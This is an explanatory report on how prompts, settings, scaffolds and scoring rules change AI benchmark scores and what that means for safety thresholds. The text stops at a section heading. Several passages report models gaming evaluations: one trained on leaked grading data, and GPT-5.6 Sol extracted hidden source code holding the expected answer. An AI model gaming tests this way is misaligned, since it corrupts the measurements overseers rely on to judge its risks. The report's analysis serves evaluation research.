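# How much of an AI model's measured capability comes from elicitation, and how far lab staff's reports of the gap can be trusted

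## What elicitation is and how the gap is expressed

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get the best performance from a given AI model on a task. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text and produces text in reply to text. The task usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The same model can earn very different benchmark scores depending on how the evaluator runs it, and the difference between two such scores is the elicitation gap.

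Suppose someone gives a model photographs of forty receipts and asks how much a household spent on food last year. If the user just pastes them in and asks for the total, the answer may well be wrong. The user could change the prompt (the text the model receives) to ask for a list of every item before the total. Many models also have settings, such as how long to reason before answering. A scaffold, or harness, is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. In this case, it might provide a calculator, a file for the running list and a chance to look again at a smudged receipt. The inference budget is how many tokens (fragments of words) or attempts, or how much time or money, the model may use. With a larger budget, the model could do the whole job five times and keep the most common total. A user with a few hundred old receipts and their totals could also train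 the model further on them.

Further training fits slightly less well in that list because it alters the model itself, but evaluators include it anyway. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, asks for at least basic fine-tuning (a short round of further training) in following instructions and using tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training did. The thought is that so little training mostly brings out skills the model already has, though there is no sharp line between doing that and adding new ones.

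### Why a score is a lower bound

Write S(M, e) for the score of model M under technique e, where e covers the prompt, settings, scaffold, budget and any extra training. Then

gap = S(M, better technique) − S(M, stated technique).

The size of the gap means little unless the reader knows both techniques, because a careless starting setup will produce a large gap even if the "better" technique is ordinary.

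S also needs a rule for what counts as success. A common one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. A model that gets a task right 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 83%, but it gets all five right only about once in 400 tries. The 83% is a fair measure of what the model can do only if someone can pick out the right answer among the five. This is easy for a password, which a user can test right away, but very hard for a medical opinion. The choice of rule can even reverse a ranking. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models on the same questions in several wordings and compared pairs of models with nearly equal average success. For about half of those pairs, which model looked better depended on whether a model had to succeed on just one of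 five wordings or on all five.

There are too many possible prompts, programs and training sets to try them all, so nobody knows which technique would get the best score from a model. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different technique. A measured score S(M, e) is therefore a lower bound on S(M, e*), the score that model M would get with the unknown best technique e*, whatever technique e the evaluator picked.

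Evaluators mostly accept that their own results are lower bounds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, deliberately used simple methods and describes its results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points by changing only the scaffold, and notes that METR also regards its own published results as lower bounds.

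METR's 2024 guidelines try to estimate some of the capability that elicitation has not revealed by classifying the model's failures. A failure is "spurious" if, for example, the software around the model accidentally cut off the task instructions. The evaluator should then fix the fault and rerun the task, or count it as a success. A failure is "real" if, for example, the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and it still counts as a failure once the evaluator has made a reasonable attempt to fix it. "Tradeoffs" are failures with an easy fix that might hurt performance on other tasks, such as when a model runs out of budget because it checks every step so carefully.

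This is sensible, but it still gives only a lower bound on the model's capability. METR allows that a "real" failure may come from the model's limits or from an inadequate scaffold, and an evaluator often cannot tell which from the failed run. METR also called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet tested whether failures fall into these groups.

Treating a score as a lower bound on capability assumes that the score isn't inflated. A model may have seen the solutions in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, warns that a model with web access can sometimes find the original dataset or sites that reproduce parts of the problems. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score has also partly selected for luck. METR's remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and take the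 score from another.

Lower bounds also can't show which of two models is better. If model A can do at least 60% of tasks and model B at least 50%, B may still be the better model, because its evaluator may have tried less hard. Such differences in effort are normal. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolds for two of the models in its original paper on time horizons (a measure explained below) and did lighter work on the rest.

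### The units

Percentage points are the most common unit for the gap and the easiest to misread. If one technique takes a model from 60% to 80% and another takes a model from 90% to 95%, both halve the error rate, the first from 40% to 20% and the second from 10% to 5%. Measured in percentage points, however, the first gain looks four times as large, at 20 points compared with 5.

For a starting score s₀ and a new score s₁, the share of errors removed is (s₁ − s₀)/(1 − s₀). The odds ratio is the odds of success at the new score, s₁/(1 − s₁), divided by the odds at the starting score, s₀/(1 − s₀). It suits logistic regression, which Starace uses, because that method models the logarithm of the odds.

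| Change in score | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Odds ratio | Multiple of old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 20 | 50% | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 2.11 | 1.06 |
| 94.00% to 96.36% | 2.36 | 39% | 1.69 | 1.03 |

The last row is a real case from *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), which compared two prompts for GPT-5 on 1,317 problems. A plain request for step-by-step reasoning beat a more heavily constrained prompt by 2.36 points. That small difference in score meant 48 wrong answers instead of about 79.

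Counting errors can understate an improvement near the top of the scale. If 3% of a benchmark's questions have faulty answer keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A rise from 90% to 95% then removes five of the seven points of avoidable error, although the measured error rate only halves.

The last column of the table, the multiple of the old score, depends heavily on where the model started. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, scores rose by 14.2 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and by 14.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. These gains are nearly equal in points, but the multiples are 1.40 and 1.27 because the models started lower on HealthBench.

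Every unit so far is tied to one set of tasks and can show little further improvement once a model approaches a perfect score. METR's time horizon partly avoids these limits. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. If a better scaffold raises a model's time horizon from one hour to an hour and a half, the gap is a factor of 1.5. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial scaffolds with METR's own in these terms.

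A gain stated as a multiple of time horizon can look much larger than the change in success rates behind it. Suppose the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^a, where h is the 50% horizon and a measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. A technique that multiplies the horizon by m multiplies the odds on each task by m^a. If a is 0.5, doubling the odds quadruples the horizon.

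A gap between horizons can also be expressed in months of frontier progress, meaning the time the best available models would take to improve by the same factor. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months, a gap of a factor of m equals D × log₂(m) months. A factor of 1.5 is about 2.3 months if the doubling time is four months and about 4.1 if it is seven, so the result depends heavily on the estimated doubling time.

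The same difficulty arises with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, which combines many benchmarks. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that test language models and found that the median paper's models stood 10.45 ECI points behind the best one publicly available at the time. They give Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of February 2025, a value of 142.0; GPT-5, of August 2025, defines 150 on the scale. At the pace between those two, 10.45 points is a little over seven months. Measured instead from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and scores 149.9, it is nearly a year. (Gringras and Salahshoor call their quantity the "publication elicitation gap". It largely compares different models, so it is not an elicitation gap in the sense of the formula above.)

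Davidson and colleagues introduced compute-equivalent gain, which expresses the improvement from a technique as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute C uses the technique, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model with extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20 on those tests.

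Expressing gains as equivalent training compute allows comparison across benchmarks whose scores are not comparable. The weakness is that extra training compute tends to help with nearly every task, while some techniques help with only a few, as a calculator does with arithmetic. InstructGPT, a model with extra training in following instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. These figures are estimates from other people's published results on models from 2023 and earlier, and they are weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

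### Three quantities that people confuse

The elicitation gap is the difference between the same model's scores on one test under different elicitation. Poor elicitation makes a score understate what the model can do. Even a high score may be a poor guide to whether the model's work is useful, and it usually overstates that usefulness.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared automatic benchmark scores with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025 for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI-written changes was about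 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

The 24-point gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts overlaps somewhat with unexploited capability, meaning performance a model could already deliver with better elicitation but does not yet. METR does not treat its result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might well have resolved many of the complaints about style and project standards. Still, the gap does not amount to 24 points of unexploited capability.

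Uplift, a separate quantity, is how much more a person or organisation achieves with AI than without it. It depends on the person's skill, the work and how long it takes to check the model's output. It can be negative even when the model's test scores are high. METR reports that experienced open-source developers in its early-2025 study worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

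Most staff surveys ask about uplift, including METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers. Even there, the word covers more than one quantity, since METR asked separately about the speed of work and the value of what respondents produced. McFadyen and colleagues instead use "uplift" for a rise in a benchmark score, which is an elicitation gap.

### Why the gap matters for danger thresholds

A developer that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs an upper bound on its capability, which testing does not supply. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that AI companies set a capability threshold for each area of danger and express it as a score on a test. If the threshold is 50% on a test of hacking ability, a model that scores 55% has crossed it, barring memorised answers or some other fault in the test. A model that scores 40% may also have crossed it unnoticed, because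 a better scaffold might raise its score by 15 points.

The usual way to allow for the elicitation gap is to add a margin. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one known to be hazardous. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to achieve such an improvement.

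The width of the margin should depend on who might try to elicit the model's capabilities. METR lists people who steal the model, employees who modify it, and a large public of users trying many different approaches. McFadyen and colleagues add that results at very large budgets apply to well-resourced attackers, and results at small budgets to everyone else. The margin should also allow for techniques developed after the test, which may appear a year later, often at little cost. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download needs a wider margin from the start, because it cannot restrict access when such techniques appear, as a developer running the model on its own servers can.

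## How prompts, settings and scoring rules change a score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The model only has to choose a letter, which makes this one of the simplest kinds of benchmark. The evaluator still has to decide how to word the request, how to set up the model, whose servers to run it on, how to find the letter in the reply and what to do if there isn't one. Epoch AI describes these decisions in a post on why scores for the same benchmark disagree. Many of the decisions make little difference alone, but their effects can add up.

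### The wording of the question

Epoch AI compares four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond, and no two of them use the same prompt. One from EleutherAI, a research group, adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. The prompt in OpenAI's general testing program also includes an instruction to think step by step, plus one to end the reply with a line giving the word "Answer" followed by a letter. A program from the chip company Groq includes only the instruction about the last line. OpenAI's program for gpt-oss, a model which anyone can download, includes only an instruction to give the letter.

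The programs also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. EleutherAI's usual default is 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely one. The default is 1 in the gpt-oss program and 0.5 in the other two.

When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. A six-point difference on this benchmark is only about twelve questions, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much, so the result doesn't show that any prompt was better. Epoch AI thinks the prompt now matters little on simple benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The prompt mattered more for older models, and it can still matter a lot when a model carries out a long task with tools.

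### Worked examples and step-by-step instructions

Two of the best-known prompting techniques date from a time when models tended to answer without working through the problem first. An evaluator can put a few solved problems before the question (few-shot prompting) or tell the model to think step by step. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on GSM8K, a benchmark of about 1,300 school mathematics problems. It used three small models from 2024: Mathstral, which was specially trained in mathematical reasoning; Qwen2.5, a general model with some strength in it; and Llama 3.1, a general model without that focus. Each result is an average over ten random selections of solved problems from the benchmark's training set.

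| Accuracy on GSM8K | Problem only | With "think step by step" | Best with the benchmark's solved examples | Best with the model's own solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Llama gained 14 points when told to think step by step, while the other two models gained a little over 2, presumably because they already reasoned that way. The benchmark's solved examples helped Llama almost as much, but they lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this drop to distraction, since the model has to imitate someone else's style and format while it does the mathematics. The last column supports this explanation, because Mathstral's score fell little or not at all when it had written the examples itself.

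The evidence from Qwen is weaker than the paper suggests. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen's best result with the benchmark's examples was 83.4%, a loss of about 5 points. But their table includes a result of 87.6%, from a setup with four examples and a more lenient method of reading the answer. By that figure, the examples lowered Qwen's score by only one point.

Other studies show a similar split between weak and strong models. *TEMPER* (2026) also used GSM8K and found that twelve open-source models averaged 74.9% accuracy with eight worked examples and 80.9% with a plain step-by-step instruction. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), examples raised the mean score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.525 to 0.866, but the larger Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Llama 4 Scout scored best without any.

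Even telling a model to reason step by step can lower its score. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Among models that scored above 75% without help, the instruction lowered accuracy by 11.14% on average, but the effect varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 15.74%. Some of the drop may come from how these models were selected, since models picked for a high score under one prompt will tend to do worse under another. The same instruction raised the 34B version of Code Llama from 6.48% to over 62%. Worked examples raised accuracy by 25.08% for Claude 3 Haiku but lowered it by 6.81% for the stronger Claude 3 Opus.

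Most of these models are old or small, and Mathstral is only distantly related to today's reasoning models. The best evidence here for reasoning models is Epoch AI's result for gpt-oss and the 2.36 points that GPT-5 gained from the plainer of two prompts, as the previous section described. Both suggest that wording now changes a strong model's score by a few points at most on short questions, and that elaborate instructions are more likely to lower the score than to raise it. This may not extend to expert personas, prompts such as "you are a professor of chemistry", which Pushkin and colleagues did not test.

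### Settings that fail unnoticed

A higher reasoning-effort setting usually helps, but not always. *AltRA-Test* (2026) measured how well models can stand in for human annotators. When three Gemini models went from low to high effort, this measure rose from 0.02 to 0.04 on average, but the effect was mixed across models and datasets.

A setting affects a score only if it reaches the model. Evaluators often run open models on other companies' servers, sometimes through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Epoch AI found that when gpt-oss requests went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, Bedrock did not receive the right effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator unaware of the fault might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

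To see how much the provider matters, Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and kept everything else the same. Every model's score varied between providers. Some providers returned empty or cut-off replies, and some allowed shorter replies than they advertised. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for this benchmark, which is more than certain providers permit. Others rejected requests when they received too many, and Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, which it does not do for the scores it normally publishes. These faults were worse for a newly released model, GLM-4.6, than for an established one, although new models are the ones people most want to see tested.

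The format of the request can also affect scores. Minimax, a Chinese AI company, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, differ by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one that most testing software uses. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both are developers' claims about their own products, but 23 points is far larger than the effect of any prompt on a strong model in the studies above.

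Large companies make such mistakes with their own models too. Every model has a context limit, the number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the prompt, its own earlier work and the output of its tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a bug in the company's tests of AI research ability that limited models to 200,000 tokens, even if they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and published the updated scores without the old ones. It says the changes do not affect its earlier decisions about the model's risks.

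Anthropic used these tests to rule out dangerous ability, taking failure as clear evidence that a model lacked it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model already did so well on most of the tests that they could no longer rule anything out, and that the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. Higher scores could therefore hardly have changed the decision. But if a model had narrowly failed the tests, the same bug could have hidden a dangerous ability.

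### Reading and marking the answer

Once the model has replied, a program has to find the answer in the reply. GSM8K's solutions put four hash signs before the final number, so one simple rule is to look for the last number that follows those signs. Pushkin and colleagues compared this rule with asking the model, in a second request, to state only the final number. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% under the rule and 86.9% with the second request.

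Nearly all of that difference is formatting. After sixteen examples, Qwen had learned to use the hash signs and scored 81.1% under the rule. Measured by the rule alone, going from one example to sixteen added 78 points. With the second request, the same fifteen additional examples lowered the score by 2.4 points. An explicit instruction about the format also solved most of the problem, raising the score under the rule to 83.3% with a single example. Something similar might explain the large gain for Llama 3.1 8B in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, where the model failed in a very consistent way without examples.

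Some benchmarks use another language model to grade free-form answers, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of grader can have a sizeable effect on the score. Evaluators also have to decide which problems and attempts to count. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. For most of the AI research tests on Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 30 trials and reported the highest score. Occasional faults that spoil a run are unlikely to lower a score chosen this way, but a single run in which the model cheats undetected can determine it.

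In one task, Mythos Preview cheated by finding the data used for grading and training its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the trials that its checks had flagged, and people reviewed every run that set a top score. Correcting for cheating sometimes changes a score very little. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, a better cheating detector found three more improper solutions by Opus 4.6, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

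METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a score can depend on how cheating is counted. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On METR's standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours.

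The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest. In the terms of the previous section, and with a doubling time of four months, that is about a year and a half of frontier progress, all from one decision about marking. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

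Each of METR's three rules has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving cheats out removes the most informative tasks, and METR had no data left for several of the long ones. Counting them as failures avoids exaggerating capability but may understate it, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Anthropic checked this for another setup of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, in which several copies of the model worked together. It blocked the leaked material behind 11 improper solutions and reran those problems, and the model solved 8 properly. Rerunning the task with the shortcut closed seems better than any of METR's three options, though it would be far more expensive on tasks that take a person days. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, and therefore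 its score.

### Old models and weak technique in published research

Readers of academic papers usually can't check how prompts, settings and scoring rules affected a score, because few papers describe their setup in full. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure this problem in an audit of the literature. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used a language model to sort 112,303 records of papers from January 2022 to April 2026. Of those papers, 18,574 tested a named language model in an applied field such as medicine, law or coding.

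The audit gives each model one ECI value, whatever the setup, so the median gap of 10.45 ECI points between a paper's model and the best one available at the time of testing reflects only the choice of model. A paper that tests the best model with a careless prompt has a gap of zero.

The median of 10.45 points is uncertain even as a measure of how old or weak the models are. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median falls to 3.83 points if they assume a full year, and rises to 14.84 if they assume no delay. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median is 3.52, about a third of the headline figure. This figure is more reliable, but it may not hold for the other papers, because medical papers give a test date much more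 often than coding papers do. Gringras and Salahshoor also conclude that their data cannot isolate the effect of slow peer review.

The audit measures only what papers disclose about technique. Of 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% state whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools disclose anything about tool use, and about 1% report every setting that applies. A paper that omits these details may still have used good settings, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how many points were lost to poor settings.

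In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, a score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine downgrades. This 71-point drop does not measure the effect of weak technique. Three of the downgrades come from direct measurements, but each also switches to an older model. The step labelled "scaffold", for example, replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other six are estimates from the nearest public comparisons, and multiplying all nine effects together assumes that they are independent. Measuring the effect of weak technique would require rerunning the papers' tests on the same models with a better setup, which Gringras and Salahshoor did not do.

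## How the scaffold changes a score

A model can answer a GPQA-Diamond question in a single reply, but fixing a bug in a large program takes dozens of steps. A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a test on its own. The scaffold turns that text into actions and shows the model the results. For multi-step tasks like this, Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up the test.

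### What the parts of a scaffold do

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, which is a loop. The software sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model chooses its next action. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

Even this loop involves many decisions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists how the software builds the context, calls tools, reads the model's replies, retries, summarises and stops. A choice that fixes one kind of failure often causes another.

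Scaffolds differ in the tools they give the model. The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files, which should spare the model some clumsy commands. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that both also gave the model a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 runs, the model rebuilt a component with that version and the grader then crashed, so the runs counted as failures.

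Each action and its output make the conversation longer, so a long task can exceed the model's context limit. The scaffold can drop the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Either keeps the run going but may remove information the model needs later. In Starace's study, the software sometimes saved space by removing earlier steps that contained web addresses. Anthropic's page-fetching tool then returned an error because the address was no longer in the conversation. Anthropic's programming library couldn't read that error, and the run failed.

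A written plan can help a model stay on course during a long task and give its answer in the right form. It can also make the model persist with a bad idea. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's commercial scaffold Claude Code, made a four-step plan, did not identify its solution as poor until the fourth step, and submitted it anyway.

Some scaffolds add a review step. In METR's Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated one. This can catch a mistake before it is carried out, but it takes several calls to the model for each action, and copies of one model may well overlook the same mistakes.

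Retries can fix failures unrelated to the model, such as a request that times out, but another attempt after a wrong answer amounts to a larger inference budget. The rule for ending a run also affects the score. Commercial scaffolds assume that a user is present. In Codex, OpenAI's commercial scaffold, GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering to do more if the user wanted, although no user was there to reply. METR thinks that prompts telling the model not to give up early might moderately improve its performance.

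### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace's study is the fullest controlled comparison of scaffolds on current models. It uses GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for a general assistant that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then tested five models on each of three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. Of these, 53 were from Level 1, the easiest of three levels, and 86 were from Level 2.

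One scaffold was ReAct. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a short plan, carries it out with tools and then judges its answer, which it can send back for more work. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The error with Anthropic's page-fetching tool ended 314 of the 6,255 planned runs, all of which used Claude models on the two planning scaffolds. Starace reports results both without these runs and with them counted as wrong. The accuracies in this table exclude these runs.

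| Level 2 of GAIA | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Best minus worst, in points | The same, if lost runs count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

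The often-quoted 28-point difference is between Opus's scores with ReAct and with planner-actor-rater. Leaving out the lost runs amounts to assuming they would have succeeded as often as the others. This may be too generous, because runs that look up many pages are more likely to hit the fault and may also be on harder questions. Counting all the lost runs as wrong is surely too harsh. The true difference for Opus is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

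It is also unclear how much of that difference comes from planning. The registered design called for the same tools on every scaffold, but ReAct ran with a web browser in place of the search tool and had no text editor. Tools are part of the scaffold, so the difference is still a scaffold effect, but better tools could account for most of it. The two planning scaffolds did share the same tools, and their scores differ by only 1.3 points for Opus. The gap is larger for other models. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher without it.

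Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, this held for the Claude models when the lost runs were excluded, with the gap falling from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2, the gap was largest for Opus, the strongest of the three. Starace concludes that the gap does not necessarily shrink as models improve, and suggests that Opus may have had more room to improve on the harder questions.

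The evidence is less clear when comparing models from different companies. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 had the highest scores with ReAct and the smallest gap between its best and worst scaffolds, which fits the original prediction. Its gap may even be noise. The best of three scores minus the worst can never be negative, so chance alone will produce a gap. None of the differences between pairs of scaffolds was statistically significant for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also believes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

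Two other predictions did little better. The rater scaffold beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Claude models, but not clearly for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace also expected the planner-executor scaffold to help most on questions with attached documents, but found no support for this after excluding the lost runs, though only 16 questions had attachments.

At Level 2, the planning scaffolds made fewer tool calls per attempt, averaging 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-executor, against 22 for ReAct. Among attempts in which a tool call failed, 57% still ended in a correct answer with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-executor, compared with 38% with ReAct. But all the models ran with their reasoning modes off. A model that reasons at length before acting already does some planning, so it might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

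### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect comes from a difference in what information the scaffold retains. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal as it plays, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, normally uses a deliberately plain scaffold called the Standard harness.

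In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as the company's products do. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

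OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of a later model support the same conclusion. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on a semi-private set of games with the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The best score on the same set was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses OpenAI's compaction method.

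Those two figures come from different reasoning-effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is about 36 points when both run at maximum effort, 45 at high effort and more than 80 at low effort, where the model scores 17.5% on the Standard harness. With reasoning turned off, its Standard score rises to 35.2%. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes that are kept, but ARC Prize does not test this explanation. On the Provider Adapter harness, the model scores at least 96.7% at every effort setting.

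The better score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort setting that the model solved with both harnesses.

### Where the scaffold made little difference

If memory and planning can matter this much, commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex should have a large advantage over a plain loop. Their prompts are much more elaborate than those in METR's scaffolds, and their developers have optimised the products for their own models. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested whether they produced longer time horizons than METR's scaffolds, comparing Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

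Neither commercial scaffold was clearly better. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random samples of the results (a method called bootstrapping). Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result, and METR had also found no major improvement in earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

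This is good evidence against a very large advantage, but time horizon estimates have wide margins of error, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic also acknowledges that a related model, GPT-5-Codex, might work much better in Codex than GPT-5 does. He doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large gap.

Some users find METR's result hard to believe. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that it doesn't show up in METR's chart because METR doesn't test models in them. METR had in fact tested several models in them, although most of its published horizons come from its own scaffolds. The post could still be right about practical improvement. Users can correct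 Claude Code as it works, whereas METR's tasks run without human input. A scaffold that makes correction easier could help users a lot without raising an autonomous benchmark score.

Dan and colleagues also found mostly small differences between scaffolds when they ran three openly available models on 642 software tasks with mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold had a larger effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

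Part of the reason is that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already solved at least 95.6% of the tasks on every scaffold, so changing the scaffold could add at most 4.4 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a difference of about 22 points. Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, a range of about 8 points, and GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44. With one attempt at each of 51 tasks, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

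### What separates the large effects from the small

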